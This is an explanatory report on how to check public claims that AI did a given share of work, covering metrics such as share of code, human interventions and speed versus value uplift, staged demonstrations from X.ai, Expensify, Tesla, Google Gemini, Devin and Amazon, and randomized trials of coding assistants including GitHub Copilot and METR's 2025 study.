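# Checking public claims about how much of the work AI did

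## What a claim about AI's share of the work can mean

The common public claim "AI built this" is short for saying that an AI system did most or all of the work on a product, a piece of software or a research result. Companies make such claims to customers and investors, and individuals make them online. The claim usually comes with a showcase, which is a product, video or story presented publicly as evidence of what an AI system can do. Many recent showcases involve agents, which are AI models that take many steps by themselves, such as writing files and running programs, to reach a goal.

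The sentence can carry five separate claims:

1. The output is real: the product exists, and nobody staged the video.
2. AI produced it, and not people or conventional software.
3. No person helped.
4. It works as described.
5. It saved time or money.

Any of these can be true while another is false. For example, a program may run well even though a person wrote the hard part, or an agent may write every line unaided but produce a program that crashes on unusual input. The term "AI washing" refers to one kind of overstatement, presenting a product or company as more reliant on AI than it is.

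People who disagree about a showcase are often judging it by different items on this list. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues) gives this as one reason why opinions split so sharply over two well-known programs that agents had written. The builders had not specified what they were measuring. The programs were very impressive as evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-defined task, but less so as software for ordinary users. Many of the complaints concerned reliability and ease of maintenance, which are hard to write into a task in advance.

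### Share of code and human interventions

For software, companies most readily quote the share of code, which is the fraction of a body of code that they attribute to AI. This figure depends on whether they count characters typed, lines merged, or all code that anyone ever ran. Merged code is code that a project has accepted into its shared codebase. Much useful code is never merged, such as a script that a researcher runs once to draw a chart. AI writes many of these scripts, so including them can make AI's share much higher than its share of merged lines, as Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out.

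In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic counts the merged lines of code that it can trace to its model Claude. The remaining lines include some that Claude wrote but Anthropic could not trace, as well as files that other software generated automatically, so the human share is smaller than the remainder.

Even an exact figure for AI's share of the code would not show how hard each line was to write, what it was worth or who decided that the program needed it. A line of routine test code counts the same as a line of the central algorithm. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the amount of code as easy to gather and hard to interpret, because nobody knows how it relates to research progress.

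A count of human interventions bears more directly on the claim that no person helped. A human intervention is any action by a person during an agent's run that changes its course or does part of its task. An agent can complete a task successfully and still have had human help. OpenAI looked at agent tasks set by its researchers that would have taken a person four to eight hours, and found that over half of the successful ones involved at least one intervention.

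The count of interventions starts when the run starts, so it leaves out the work of building the scaffold, which is the software, tests and instructions that people build around a model so that it can work as an agent. Kapoor and colleagues spent about eight person-hours preparing the accounts, permissions and virtual computer for one test, but their count includes none of that time. If people write thorough tests beforehand, an agent can use them to correct itself for days, and the count stays at zero even though the tests guided much of its work.

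A bare count also gives the same weight to clicking a "prove you are human" box as to redesigning the whole program, and it is little evidence of whether anyone understood the result. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that an intervention rate cannot distinguish a person who understood the code from one who kept sending the agent back until the output looked right.

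AI's help comes in degrees, so a scale can describe it better than a yes or no. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rates each task in AI research from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large chunks of the task under close direction, and a person combines them. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. Many products described as "built by AI" would rate a 3 or 4. Epoch AI acknowledges that its ratings are quite subjective.

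### Hours saved, speed uplift and value uplift

Hours saved are the hours the work would have taken without AI, minus the hours it took with AI. The work is done only one way, so someone has to estimate how long it would have taken the other way. Often the worker makes this estimate, and the result is a self-report, which is a person's own estimate of how much AI helped rather than a measurement.

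An outsider can make an estimate too. Epoch AI had three AI models read merged changes in a public codebase and estimate how long each would have taken one experienced engineer without AI. Their estimates ranked the changes in a similar order, but on the median change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats such figures as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something different.

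Speed uplift is how many times faster a given set of tasks goes with AI than without it. It can be far from the share of code AI wrote. In an example with invented numbers, a programmer merges 1,000 lines, of which AI wrote 900, or 90%. Without AI, the job would have taken 100 hours, with 50 spent on coding and 50 on meetings, design and review. AI makes the coding ten times faster, so it takes 5 hours, but the other work still takes 50. The whole job takes 55 hours instead of 100, which makes it about 1.8 times faster.

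Even if the coding had taken no time at all, the gain would still have stopped at a factor of 2. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. Anthropic applies the rule to organisations and has found that human review of code is becoming a bottleneck as the volume of code grows.

A 90% share does not imply the tenfold gain in coding, which was a separate assumption. If the 100 lines left to the programmer were the difficult ones, or if checking the other 900 took most of a week, the coding sped up by much less.

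A further complication is that some of the lines would never have existed without AI. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and reported that 27% of the work they did with Claude consisted of tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 lines, all written by AI, make up a dashboard that the programmer would not have written by hand. The original 100-hour job then contained only the other 500 lines. The numbers below are again invented, and the last column gives value in arbitrary units.

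| Work | Lines | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original job | 500 | 100 | 55 | 100 |
| Dashboard | 500 | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| Both | 1,000 | 150 | 60 | 110 |

For the original job, speed uplift is 100/55, the same 1.8 as before. For everything the programmer now does, it is 150/60, or 2.5. Value uplift is how many times more valuable a person's total output is with AI than without it. The programmer used to produce one unit of value an hour and now produces 110/60, or about 1.83, provided the freed hours go to more work of equal value. So the dashboard raises speed uplift by more than a third but barely changes value uplift. The dashboard also inflates AI's share of the code, which is 80% (400 of 500 lines) when the dashboard is excluded.

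METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, argues that the three figures generally fall in this order: uplift on the old tasks is the lowest, uplift on the new tasks is the highest, and uplift in value lies between them. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, give the definitions. Let t₀ and t₁ be the hours that each task takes without and with AI, x₀ and x₁ the amount of each task that a person chooses to do without and with AI, and u the thing the person is trying to maximise, such as profit or the number of papers produced. Then, summing over all tasks:

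- uplift on old tasks = Σt₀x₀ / Σt₁x₀
- uplift on new tasks = Σt₀x₁ / Σt₁x₁
- uplift in value = u(x₁) / u(x₀)

The order holds if people divide their time so as to get the most value from it, and if doubling every kind of output doubles the value. But people misjudge where AI helps them, and then the order may not hold. If the dashboard were worth 5 units instead of 10, value uplift would be 105/60, or 1.75, which is below the uplift on the old tasks. The programmer would have produced more value by spending those five hours on the original kind of work.

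METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for tasks that people take on only because AI has made them quick, and that add much less value than the time saved suggests. For example, Cunningham and Whitfill write that one of them started using a coding agent to build personal apps in minutes, each of which would once have taken him months. This felt like an enormous gain, but he had built almost no such apps before, which is evidence that they were worth little to him relative to the effort. For tasks like these, uplift on new tasks can exceed uplift in value by any factor.

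A sceptic who times only the old tasks can make the opposite error, underestimating the gain in value. In another of METR's examples, a programmer needs a balance of documents and code changes, with value equal to the square root of their product, and AI makes code changes five times faster. Uplift on the old tasks is then 1.67, but uplift in value is 2.24 because the programmer now makes many more code changes. Uplift on the new tasks is 3.

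Value uplift is closest to what most people want to know, but it is the hardest to observe. METR has since surveyed technical workers about speed and value separately, and Kwa (2026) has used economic models to estimate growth in total output from growth in code output. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single metric tracks automation perfectly, but that several together can make up for each other's weaknesses.

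### What an outsider can check

An outsider who doubts a claim can run the product, read the code and its history, read the agent's logs, repeat the task, run an experiment, or get a court or regulator to compel testimony. These methods differ a good deal in cost, and each helps check only some of the five claims.

Running the product is the easiest check. It tests whether the output is real and works as described, but shows almost nothing about who made it. A crash is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tester may have skipped an installation step, and AI may still have done all the work on a program that crashes.

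The code and its history can also reveal parts that the builders copied from existing projects, and they record which account submitted each change and when. But they are a poor guide to AI's share. Bodkin and colleagues point out that when developers use AI on their own machines, outsiders learn of it mainly if the developers choose to disclose it. The alternatives are close monitoring of the machines, internal audits, or software that tries to infer AI use from the code's style.

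The best evidence for the claim that no person helped is the agent log, the step-by-step record of what an agent did during a run. Reviewers can check it only if the builder releases it. The log of a long run can reach hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), far more than people can read, so reviewers rely partly on automated searches. Kapoor and colleagues warn that these searches are never guaranteed to find every error. The log may also leave out work that people did before the run.

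Nearly all showcases are subject to a selection effect, because people publish the attempts that went well, and these differ systematically from the attempts they leave out. One success shows that a result is possible, but not whether it happens nine times in ten or once in fifty. Repeating the task helps address this problem, but the repeat has to be fair. Results vary from run to run, and an agent with internet access may find the first agent's published solution, which makes the second attempt easier.

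Researchers have begun to turn the one-off demonstration into a more careful method, the open-world evaluation, which tests AI on one or a few long, real tasks and relies on close study of the run instead of an automatic score. Kapoor and colleagues want evaluators to let people clear incidental obstacles during a run and to document when, why and how they stepped in. They accept an impressive use of agents as an evaluation only if there is a public, systematic record of which parts the agent did and which parts people did, and most showcases do not come with one.

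Claims about saved time need a comparison, and the strongest comparison is a randomized controlled trial. Chance decides which tasks or people may use AI, so researchers can attribute the difference in results to AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They randomly allowed or forbade AI for each of 246 tasks that 16 developers carried out in projects they knew well. Because the assignment doesn't depend on a task's difficulty or its suitability for AI, neither can systematically favour one side.

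Trials are expensive, and they are also subject to selection because developers choose whether to take part and which tasks to bring. In a February update from METR (2026), some developers said they now attempted different tasks, ones that suited AI's strengths. The time differences measured in a trial may then no longer match differences in value. A trial also cannot show how any particular product was made.

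Courts and regulators can demand internal documents and question staff under oath, so they can uncover facts that leave no public trace, such as how many people were working behind a product that its maker sold as automatic. But private critics cannot order such an inquiry, and by the time one ends, the product may be years old.

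## 2016 to 2024: demonstrations in which people did part of the work

Several of the best-known AI products and videos of these years involved more human work than customers or viewers could see. Information about that work came mostly from workers, journalists and a lawsuit.

### Services that people partly ran

In 2014 the start-up X.ai introduced Amy Ingram, an assistant that arranged meetings by email and that users praised for its humanlike tone. A 2016 Bloomberg investigation, reprinted in the trade magazine MPA, found that software guessed what each email meant and people then checked parts of almost every message before the automatic reply went out. X.ai confirmed that its trainers still verified "the vast majority" of the information to improve the system.

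Other assistants of the time used similar marketing language but relied on people to very different degrees. Software drafted replies for Facebook's assistant M, and a few dozen contractors reviewed, edited and sent every one. Facebook closed M in 2018, and The Next Web (2018) noted that the company had not said whether M ever became able to work without its operators. GoButler, which took errands by text message, described its service on its website as human-assisted AI, but two former employees said the only automation they saw was an occasional marketing text.

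Start-ups had practical reasons to work this way. *The Rise of 'Pseudo-AI'* (Solon, 2018) quotes one person as saying that using a human lets a company skip many technical and business problems, although it doesn't scale. Investors also preferred software to staff. Maran Nelson, chief executive of the scheduling service Clara, told Bloomberg that when the company was three months old, many investors congratulated it on having a fully automated bot. This frustrated her, since Clara used contractors to review some of its emails.

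The expense-tracking company Expensify attracted more attention. Its customers photographed their receipts, and its SmartScan feature supposedly extracted the merchant, date and price. In November 2017 Rochelle LaPlante, who did short paid tasks on Amazon's online marketplace Mechanical Turk, found Expensify receipts there for workers to transcribe. Quartz saw her screenshots, which included a hotel bill from Riyadh with the guest's name and bank account number.

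Expensify's software read the receipts it could and passed the rest to people. The company had done this since its launch in 2009, first through Mechanical Turk and later through workers it hired privately. It had returned to Mechanical Turk that month for a trial. David Barrett, the chief executive, replied that the human help was never a secret. He used "automated" to mean that customers did not have to type in the data themselves, and he called the method behind it "a technical detail", according to Business Insider's *Expensify CEO says its 'automated' service is 'proud' to use humans* (2017). He conceded that the company needed to update its documentation.

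Barrett's definition of automation fits the claim that the product saved customers time but not the claim that software did the work, because a room full of typists would also meet the definition.

He also gave conflicting figures for the trial's reach. He told Business Insider that it had affected about 1 in 25,000 customers, but wrote in a blog post that it had affected less than 0.00004% of users. Expensify had 4.5 million users, so the first figure means about 180 people and the second fewer than two. He probably added the percent sign by mistake, since 1/25,000 is 0.00004, or 0.004%. Neither figure covers the receipts that Expensify's own workers had been reading for years, which matter more for judging how automatic the service was.

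The Outline reported that LaPlante said several receipt apps besides Expensify also used Mechanical Turk. Axios' *What we're reading* (2018) listed email apps that promised to find discounts and travel plans by algorithm but sometimes showed private messages to people.

Critics tended to group all these cases together, although in some, people were improving the software, not doing the customer's task. At Edison Software, engineers read the emails of hundreds of users, with identities redacted, to improve a feature that suggested replies. The privacy policy did not mention this, according to a Guardian passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Sometimes the 'Bots Turn Out To Be Humans*. This is a reason to complain about privacy, but little evidence that people wrote the suggested replies.

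### Tesla's 2016 self-driving video

In October 2016 Tesla released a nearly four-minute video of a Model X driving along side streets and a highway and then parking. The man in the driver's seat never touches the wheel. According to an opening caption, he was there only for legal reasons: "He is not doing anything. The car is driving itself." Elon Musk, the chief executive, tweeted that the car had driven with "no human input at all". Carpenter (2023) pointed out in *Did Tesla's Autopilot claims cross the line?* that neither the video nor Musk mentioned any failed attempts.

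The fullest account of how Tesla made the video comes from a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer. Huang died in a 2018 crash while using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In July 2022 his family's lawyer questioned Ashok Elluswamy, who by then directed the Autopilot software and had worked on the video as an engineer. A Reuters report, KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, gives the main points of his sworn testimony:

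- Tesla had made a 3D map of a fixed route, from a house in Menlo Park, California, to its headquarters in Palo Alto.
- Drivers took control during test runs.
- A test car hit a fence in Tesla's parking lot when the team tried to show it parking without a driver.
- The video did not show what Autopilot could do in the cars that Tesla was then selling.

The New York Times had reported much the same in 2021, citing anonymous sources, so the testimony mainly added a named source speaking under oath.

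Elluswamy defended the video by saying that it aimed "to portray what was possible to build into the system". Internal emails partly support him. In one that Carscoops quotes from Bloomberg's reporting, Musk told staff that it was "fine to hardcode some of it", meaning to program fixed behaviour for the demonstration, because proper code would follow in an update. He added that he would tell the world what the car "will" be able to do, not that it could do this on delivery.

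But Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Directed Tesla Autopilot Video Saying Car Drove Itself* (2023) reports that Musk also dictated the opening text, which was in the present tense. Stumpf (2023) points out this mismatch in *Elon Musk Personally Oversaw Staged Tesla Autopilot Video*. Musk and Tesla did not respond to Reuters.

Some coverage went further than the testimony. The Reuters report opens by stating that the system could not stop at a red light, and other headlines called the drive fake. Elluswamy described a prototype that could sometimes drive a mapped route without help. According to Zeus News' *Tesla faked self-driving demo, Autopilot engineer testifies*, Tesla needed several takes to get a run with no intervention. Electrek (2023) likewise wrote that Tesla ran the route many times so that the system could complete it once. The caption may therefore have been accurate for the take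 that viewers saw, while badly misleading them about what would happen on the next one.

Official figures had pointed to this about six years before the testimony became public. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements, when the safety driver has to take over. *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* (Harris, 2017) reports that Tesla had 182 disengagements in 550 miles in 2016. All but a handful happened in four cars over one long weekend in October, possibly during the filming. According to Stumpf, Tesla drove 530 of the miles in October and averaged about 2.94 miles between disengagements.

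A system this unreliable can easily produce a flawless video, given enough attempts. Suppose the route was ten miles long and failures came at random, once every 2.94 miles on average. The chance of a run without failures would be e^(−10/2.94), or about 1 in 30. Tesla could have made 53 attempts in 530 miles and expected one or two to be free of failures. Companies counted disengagements differently, so this is only a rough guide.

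### Google's "Hands-on with Gemini"

Google launched its Gemini models in December 2023 with a video in which a person draws, holds up objects and plays with cups while talking to Gemini. Gemini appears to watch through a camera and reply aloud immediately. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, shared the video as the best way to understand what Gemini could do.

*Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* (Tom's Hardware, 2023) reports that Google gave Gemini typed prompts and uploaded stills, then dubbed in the spoken part later, so the conversation in the video never took place. A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had made the video "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text".

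The video's YouTube description did disclose that "latency has been reduced and Gemini outputs have been shortened for brevity". A viewer who read this would reasonably conclude that the real conversation had been slower and wordier, but would not learn that the model had received neither speech nor video. The writer at MobileSyrup (2023), who had called the video "clearly polished and dramatized" at the launch, still found that the staging went further than the note implied.

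Oriol Vinyals, a research leader at Google DeepMind, replied that the video illustrated what products built with Gemini "could look like" and that the team had made it to inspire developers. He repeated that the prompts and outputs were real, and he pointed to a developer blog post, published alongside the video, that explained the method. The post was a much fuller disclosure, but few viewers of the video would look there.

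Gemini produced the answers, so the video is fair evidence that it could reason about pictures. It is not evidence that Gemini could follow events as they happened, because people picked out the moments that mattered by choosing the frames. They sometimes helped with the reasoning too. In the video, Gemini seems to recognise a game of rock, paper, scissors from a moving hand, but the prompt in the developer post contains three still pictures of the hand together and a hint that this is a game.

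### Devin's freelance job

In March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin, a coding agent it described as the first AI software engineer. One of the launch videos showed Devin taking a job from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. In the video's description, Cognition invited people to watch Devin make money from messy tasks there. The job involved running a published computer-vision model that detects road damage. The video showed Devin installing the model, fixing errors and getting results on sample images.

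Carl Brown, a veteran programmer with a YouTube channel named Internet of Bugs, went through the video frame by frame the following month and then did the job himself. He made four main criticisms:

- The customer had asked for instructions on running the model on a rented Amazon server, and Devin did not deliver them.
- Some of the errors that Devin fixed were in files that Devin had written itself, not in the published project.
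- Brown needed about 36 minutes, while the timestamps on Devin's screen covered more than six hours.
- The video did not show Devin earning any money.

The comparison of times is the weakest of these points, because the timestamps may include hours when Devin was waiting for a person. The first criticism is stronger, since anyone can compare the customer's request with what Devin produced. All four criticisms concern which task Cognition chose and what it counted as finishing it, and none suggests that a person secretly wrote Devin's code.

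One video could not show how often Devin succeeded. Hamel Husain, Isaac Flath and Johno Whitaker of Answer.AI, an AI research lab, tested Devin on their own work and published *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* in January 2025. Of 20 tasks, Devin completed 3 and failed 14, and the other 3 were inconclusive. It did well at copying data from the note-taking program Notion into a spreadsheet. On another task, it spent more than a day trying to deploy several applications in a way the hosting service did not support. The testers could not predict which tasks would succeed, even when a new task resembled an earlier success.

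Twenty tasks is a small sample. With 3 successes, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 3% to 38%. But Cognition had not picked the tasks, and its own figures had already suggested a low rate. At the launch, it reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of the problems it attempted from SWE-bench, a test built from real issues in open-source software. This is close to the 15% in Answer.AI's test, though partly by luck, since the tasks were different. Anyone who read Cognition's figure alongside the video would have had a reasonable idea of what to expect.

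### Amazon's shops and Tesla's robots

Amazon's Just Walk Out system lets customers take items from the shelves and leave, then bills them automatically. In April 2024 Amazon decided to replace it in its US Amazon Fresh grocery shops with carts that scan items, which drew new attention to a 2023 report by the technology site The Information. According to the report, more than 1,000 workers in India had trained the system's AI model and manually reviewed some sales. An anonymous source who had worked on the technology said every 1,000 transactions needed as many as 700 human reviews.

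Amazon disputed this account. A representative told Scientific American (*A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People*) that the company "can't disclose numbers" but had "far fewer" workers labelling shopping data than reported. Dilip Kumar, a vice president at Amazon's cloud business, wrote that human reviewers are common wherever an AI system has to be very accurate.

The two sides were partly talking about different things, because Amazon's denial was about the number of workers and the more striking claim was about the share of sales they reviewed. A small staff can review a large share if each review is quick. Reviewers do part of the cashier's job if they correct a basket before the customer is billed, but not if they label last week's footage to train the model. The 700 figure rests on one anonymous source, and Amazon gave no rate of its own, so the dispute remains unresolved.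 Many people online overstated the evidence when they said that workers in India were simply watching customers shop and ringing up their purchases.

Remote operators can go unnoticed even when the audience is in the same room as the machine. At an event near Los Angeles in October 2024, Tesla's humanoid Optimus robots served drinks, played games and chatted with guests. Bloomberg reported that Tesla staff had controlled many of these interactions remotely. According to one attendee, an engineer said the robots used AI to walk, which would mean that software and people had shared the work. Tesla made no general announcement to the guests about the operators, though when one guest asked, a robot's voice replied that it was getting help from a human.

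### Which of these a disclosure would have cured

People can contribute to a demonstration by editing the recording, doing the task in place of the AI, stepping in when the AI struggles, or choosing a task on which it is likely to look good. One demonstration can combine several of these, and each calls for a different disclosure.

| Kind of staging | Main examples | What a fair disclosure would include |
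|---|---|---|
| Editing | Gemini video | The actual inputs, including stills and hints |
| Human substitution | GoButler, conversation with Optimus | Which parts a person did |
| Human back-up | X.ai, Facebook M, Expensify, Just Walk Out | How often people stepped in, and for what |
| Choice of an easy task | Tesla's mapped route, Devin's job | Who chose the task, and how many attempts failed |

Misleading editing is the easiest of these problems to fix. One more sentence under the Gemini video, taken from Google's developer post, would have corrected the false impression, and the result would still have been impressive. The note Google did publish mentioned only two edits, which may have misled viewers further, because people who read about them tend to assume there were no others.

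When a person did the work credited to AI, an honest label removes the deception but also most of the claim about AI. Early in 2024, the makers of a comedy special presented it as an AI imitation of the late comedian George Carlin. Scientific American recounts that when his estate threatened to sue, one of them admitted through a spokesperson that a person had written the jokes. If the special had been labelled that way from the start, it would have shown nothing about AI's sense of humour. A remote-controlled robot, however, still demonstrates its hands and joints. In January 2024, Musk posted a video of Optimus folding a shirt and soon added that it could not yet do this autonomously, which left viewers with a fair idea of the hardware.

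When an AI service has human back-up, readers need to know how often people step in. "Humans may review some results" is true whether people check 1 sale in 100 or 70. X.ai's admission that trainers verified the vast majority of the information was therefore much more useful than Kumar's remark that reviewers are common. Companies rarely volunteer such rates, although regulators and investors have since taken some of them to court over hidden human labour.

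Disclosure helps least when the company has chosen an easy task. If Tesla had disclosed the map, the interventions and the number of takes, viewers would have known how reliable the car was on that one route, but they would still have had to guess how it would do on their own streets. Prospective customers could learn more about Devin from Answer.AI's trial than from any caption on the Upwork video, because the testers brought their own work and reported every failure.

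## 2022 to mid-2025: productivity claims meet controlled experiments

Companies that sold coding tools in these years usually claimed that AI helps human programmers work faster, which is more modest than what Cognition claimed for Devin. Several teams tested this in randomized controlled trials. In one trial, programmers with AI finished in less than half the time, and in another they took about a fifth longer. More capable tools have since replaced all the ones these teams tested, so the results are not a guide to how much AI helps programmers today.

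### The 55% figure

GitHub, a Microsoft-owned website where programmers store and share code, opened its Copilot tool to the general public in June 2022. At the time, Copilot was an advanced autocomplete that suggested lines or whole functions as the programmer typed. GitHub's *Research*, published that September, was the first announcement of the tool's effect on speed. It reported that developers with Copilot had finished a task 55% faster than developers without it.

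*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment in full. The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, GitHub and MIT, hired 95 freelance programmers through Upwork in May and June 2022. Most of the programmers were from India or Pakistan, and they had six years' experience on average. The researchers randomly assigned 45 of them to use Copilot and 50 to work without it.

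All 95 participants had the same exercise, which was to write a toy HTTP server in JavaScript. An HTTP server is the software that answers a browser's request for a web page. This one only had to read a request as text and return the correct response, without handling real network traffic. Participants could see the 12 automatic tests their program had to pass. Their time was measured from when they opened the assignment to the first version that passed all 12. Pay depended on speed, from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

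In each group, 35 people finished. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes taken by those without it. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction was wide, from 21% to 89%.

"55% faster" understates this result, which is a speed uplift of about 2.3 (161/71). Most people would take the phrase to mean 1.55 times the speed.

The averages leave out the 25 people who did not finish, 10 with Copilot and 15 without. If most of them were slow programmers, this may have made Copilot's advantage look smaller than it was.

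The exercise itself is a bigger problem for anyone applying the figure to programming in general. It was a small new program with a complete specification and visible tests, conditions that favour an autocomplete tool. Becker and colleagues add that Copilot's training data probably contained many similar servers. Peng and colleagues acknowledged that the benefit might differ on other tasks and that they had not studied code quality.

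These limits received less attention as the figure spread. GitHub's announcement gave the task and the confidence interval, but also said the company designed its tests around "typical tasks a developer might work through in a given day". Peng and colleagues considered what a 55.8% gain would mean for the 4.6 million Americans in computing and mathematical jobs, though they did not predict such a gain. In June 2023, *Sea Change in Software Development* started from the same result and argued that Copilot's benefit was large and growing.

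By January 2024, GitHub's *Research* (2024) was saying that Copilot helps developers "code up to 55% faster". That sentence left out the exercise and, by adding "up to", presented an average as a maximum. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), a review, mentioned the 95 participants but said only that they completed "tasks" faster. In July 2026, *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) described the server exercise accurately and still listed it among studies that consistently pointed to higher productivity. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, call the 55% figure the most-repeated productivity number in the literature they reviewed.

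GitHub's 2024 post also contained a much smaller figure from ordinary work. In a randomized trial at the consulting firm Accenture, developers with Copilot produced 8.69% more pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before they become part of the shared codebase.

### Field experiments at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of Copilot in ordinary jobs. It combines trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. MIT Sloan quotes Demirer as saying that the companies designed and ran the trials, while the researchers analysed the data. Two of the six authors worked at Microsoft.

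At Microsoft and Accenture, developers were randomly assigned to have access to Copilot or not for the length of the trial. At the third company, everyone got access within about two months, but the order in which teams got it was random. The researchers counted the pull requests each developer completed per week.

| Company | Developers | Period | Change in weekly pull requests among users | Standard error |
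|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | Sept 2022 to Apr 2023 | +27.4% | 12.9 |
| Accenture | 320 | Jul to Dec 2023 | +17.9% | 18.7 |
| Electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | Sept to Oct 2023 | +54.0% | 42.6 |
| Combined | 4,867 after exclusions | | +26.1% | 10.3 |

The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance. Only Microsoft's result is clearly above zero on its own, but the combined estimate has a 95% interval of about 6% to 46%.

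The estimates were imprecise despite the large samples, partly because many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, 8.5% of those offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks. Reminders in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%, but by April developers in the comparison group were asking for Copilot too, and Microsoft ended the trial early.

To estimate the effect on people who used the tool, the researchers compared everyone who was offered it with everyone who was not, then scaled up the difference. In an invented example, the offer raises a group's output by 10%, but only 40% of the group accept. If the offer does nothing for the others, output among the users must have risen by about 25%. This method preserves the benefit of random assignment but magnifies the noise along with the effect.

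A simpler method, which compares how output changed among users and non-users, gives a combined gain of only 6%. Cui and colleagues trust this method less because people who choose to use a tool may differ from those who don't.

Their appendix also covers a second trial at Accenture, which the firm abandoned after a layoff that hit 42% of the participants. The estimated effect was 39% fewer pull requests, with a standard error of 37 percentage points, which is too imprecise to show much by itself. Including this trial lowers the combined gain from 26% to 21%. The abstract of the final version, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (*Management Science*), adds that results vary across experiments.

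Cui and colleagues measured extra output, while the Copilot exercise measured time saved, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Producing 26% more in the same time means spending about 21% less time per unit, and taking 55.8% less time means producing 126% more per hour. Measured as output per hour, the gain in the field was about a fifth of the gain in the exercise, although 26% is about half of 55.8%.

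Several differences probably contributed to the drop. Autocomplete speeds up only part of a working week. Cui and colleagues also counted anyone who had tried Copilot once as a user, even if they later stopped. The real tasks were more varied than writing a toy server. Set exercises can also show smaller effects. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) reports a trial at a large company in which developers did an assigned task about 21% faster with AI. Chance may also explain part of the gap, since the low end of the Copilot exercise's interval, 27% more output per hour, falls within Cui and colleagues' interval.

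Pull requests are an imperfect measure of output. Becker and colleagues object that AI could lead developers to split the same work into more pull requests. Cui and colleagues reply that the usual size of a pull request probably stays fairly stable within a company.

The number of successful builds, which are attempts to turn code into a running program, can rise even when each build is more likely to fail. GitHub reported 84% more successful builds at Accenture and took this as a sign of higher quality. But in Cui and colleagues' Accenture data, Copilot users ran 92% more builds, and the share that succeeded fell by 17%. Together, those changes would raise the number of successful builds by nearly 60%. The evidence on quality was more favorable at Microsoft, where reviewers approved pull requests at a rate about 10% higher.

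### METR's trial with experienced developers

The trial by Becker and colleagues, which METR published in July 2025, used real work but did not count pull requests. The 16 developers regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The projects had 1.1 million lines of code on average. The developers had worked on them for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour. For each developer, the trial went as follows:

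1. The developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split long ones into pieces of up to two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on that task.
4. The developer did the work, usually while recording the screen. If the coin flip allowed AI, any tool was permitted, and so was using none.
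5. The developer submitted the change to the project's usual review, made any corrections and reported the total time.

The developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, so splitting work into smaller pieces afterwards could not make AI look more productive. When they were allowed to use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They did most of the tasks in February and March 2025.

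They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. To estimate the difference, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

where T is the time a task took, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the remaining variation. The percentage change in time is then e^β − 1, which came to +19%. In other words, the developers worked at about 0.84 times their normal speed when they could use AI. METR gives the 95% interval as +2% to +39%.

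The equation includes the forecasts because the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder. They were forecast to take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the other tasks. A plain comparison of average times would have shown a larger slowdown of 34%.

The developers had forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts for forecasts, showing them details of the design and offering money for accuracy. On average, the economists predicted a 39% reduction in time and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

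### Explanations and objections

In recordings of 74 tasks, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they could use AI. They spent a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output, checking it and doing nothing visible on the screen. Checking and cleaning up the AI's code took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the other ten. The five were:

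- The developers expected too much of AI, so they may have used it when it did not help.
- They knew their projects so well that there was less for AI to add.
- The projects were large and complex, and developers reported that AI coped badly with this.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and over half said they often had to make major changes.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay.

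This part of the analysis is more speculative than the headline result, because it divides a small sample into even smaller groups.

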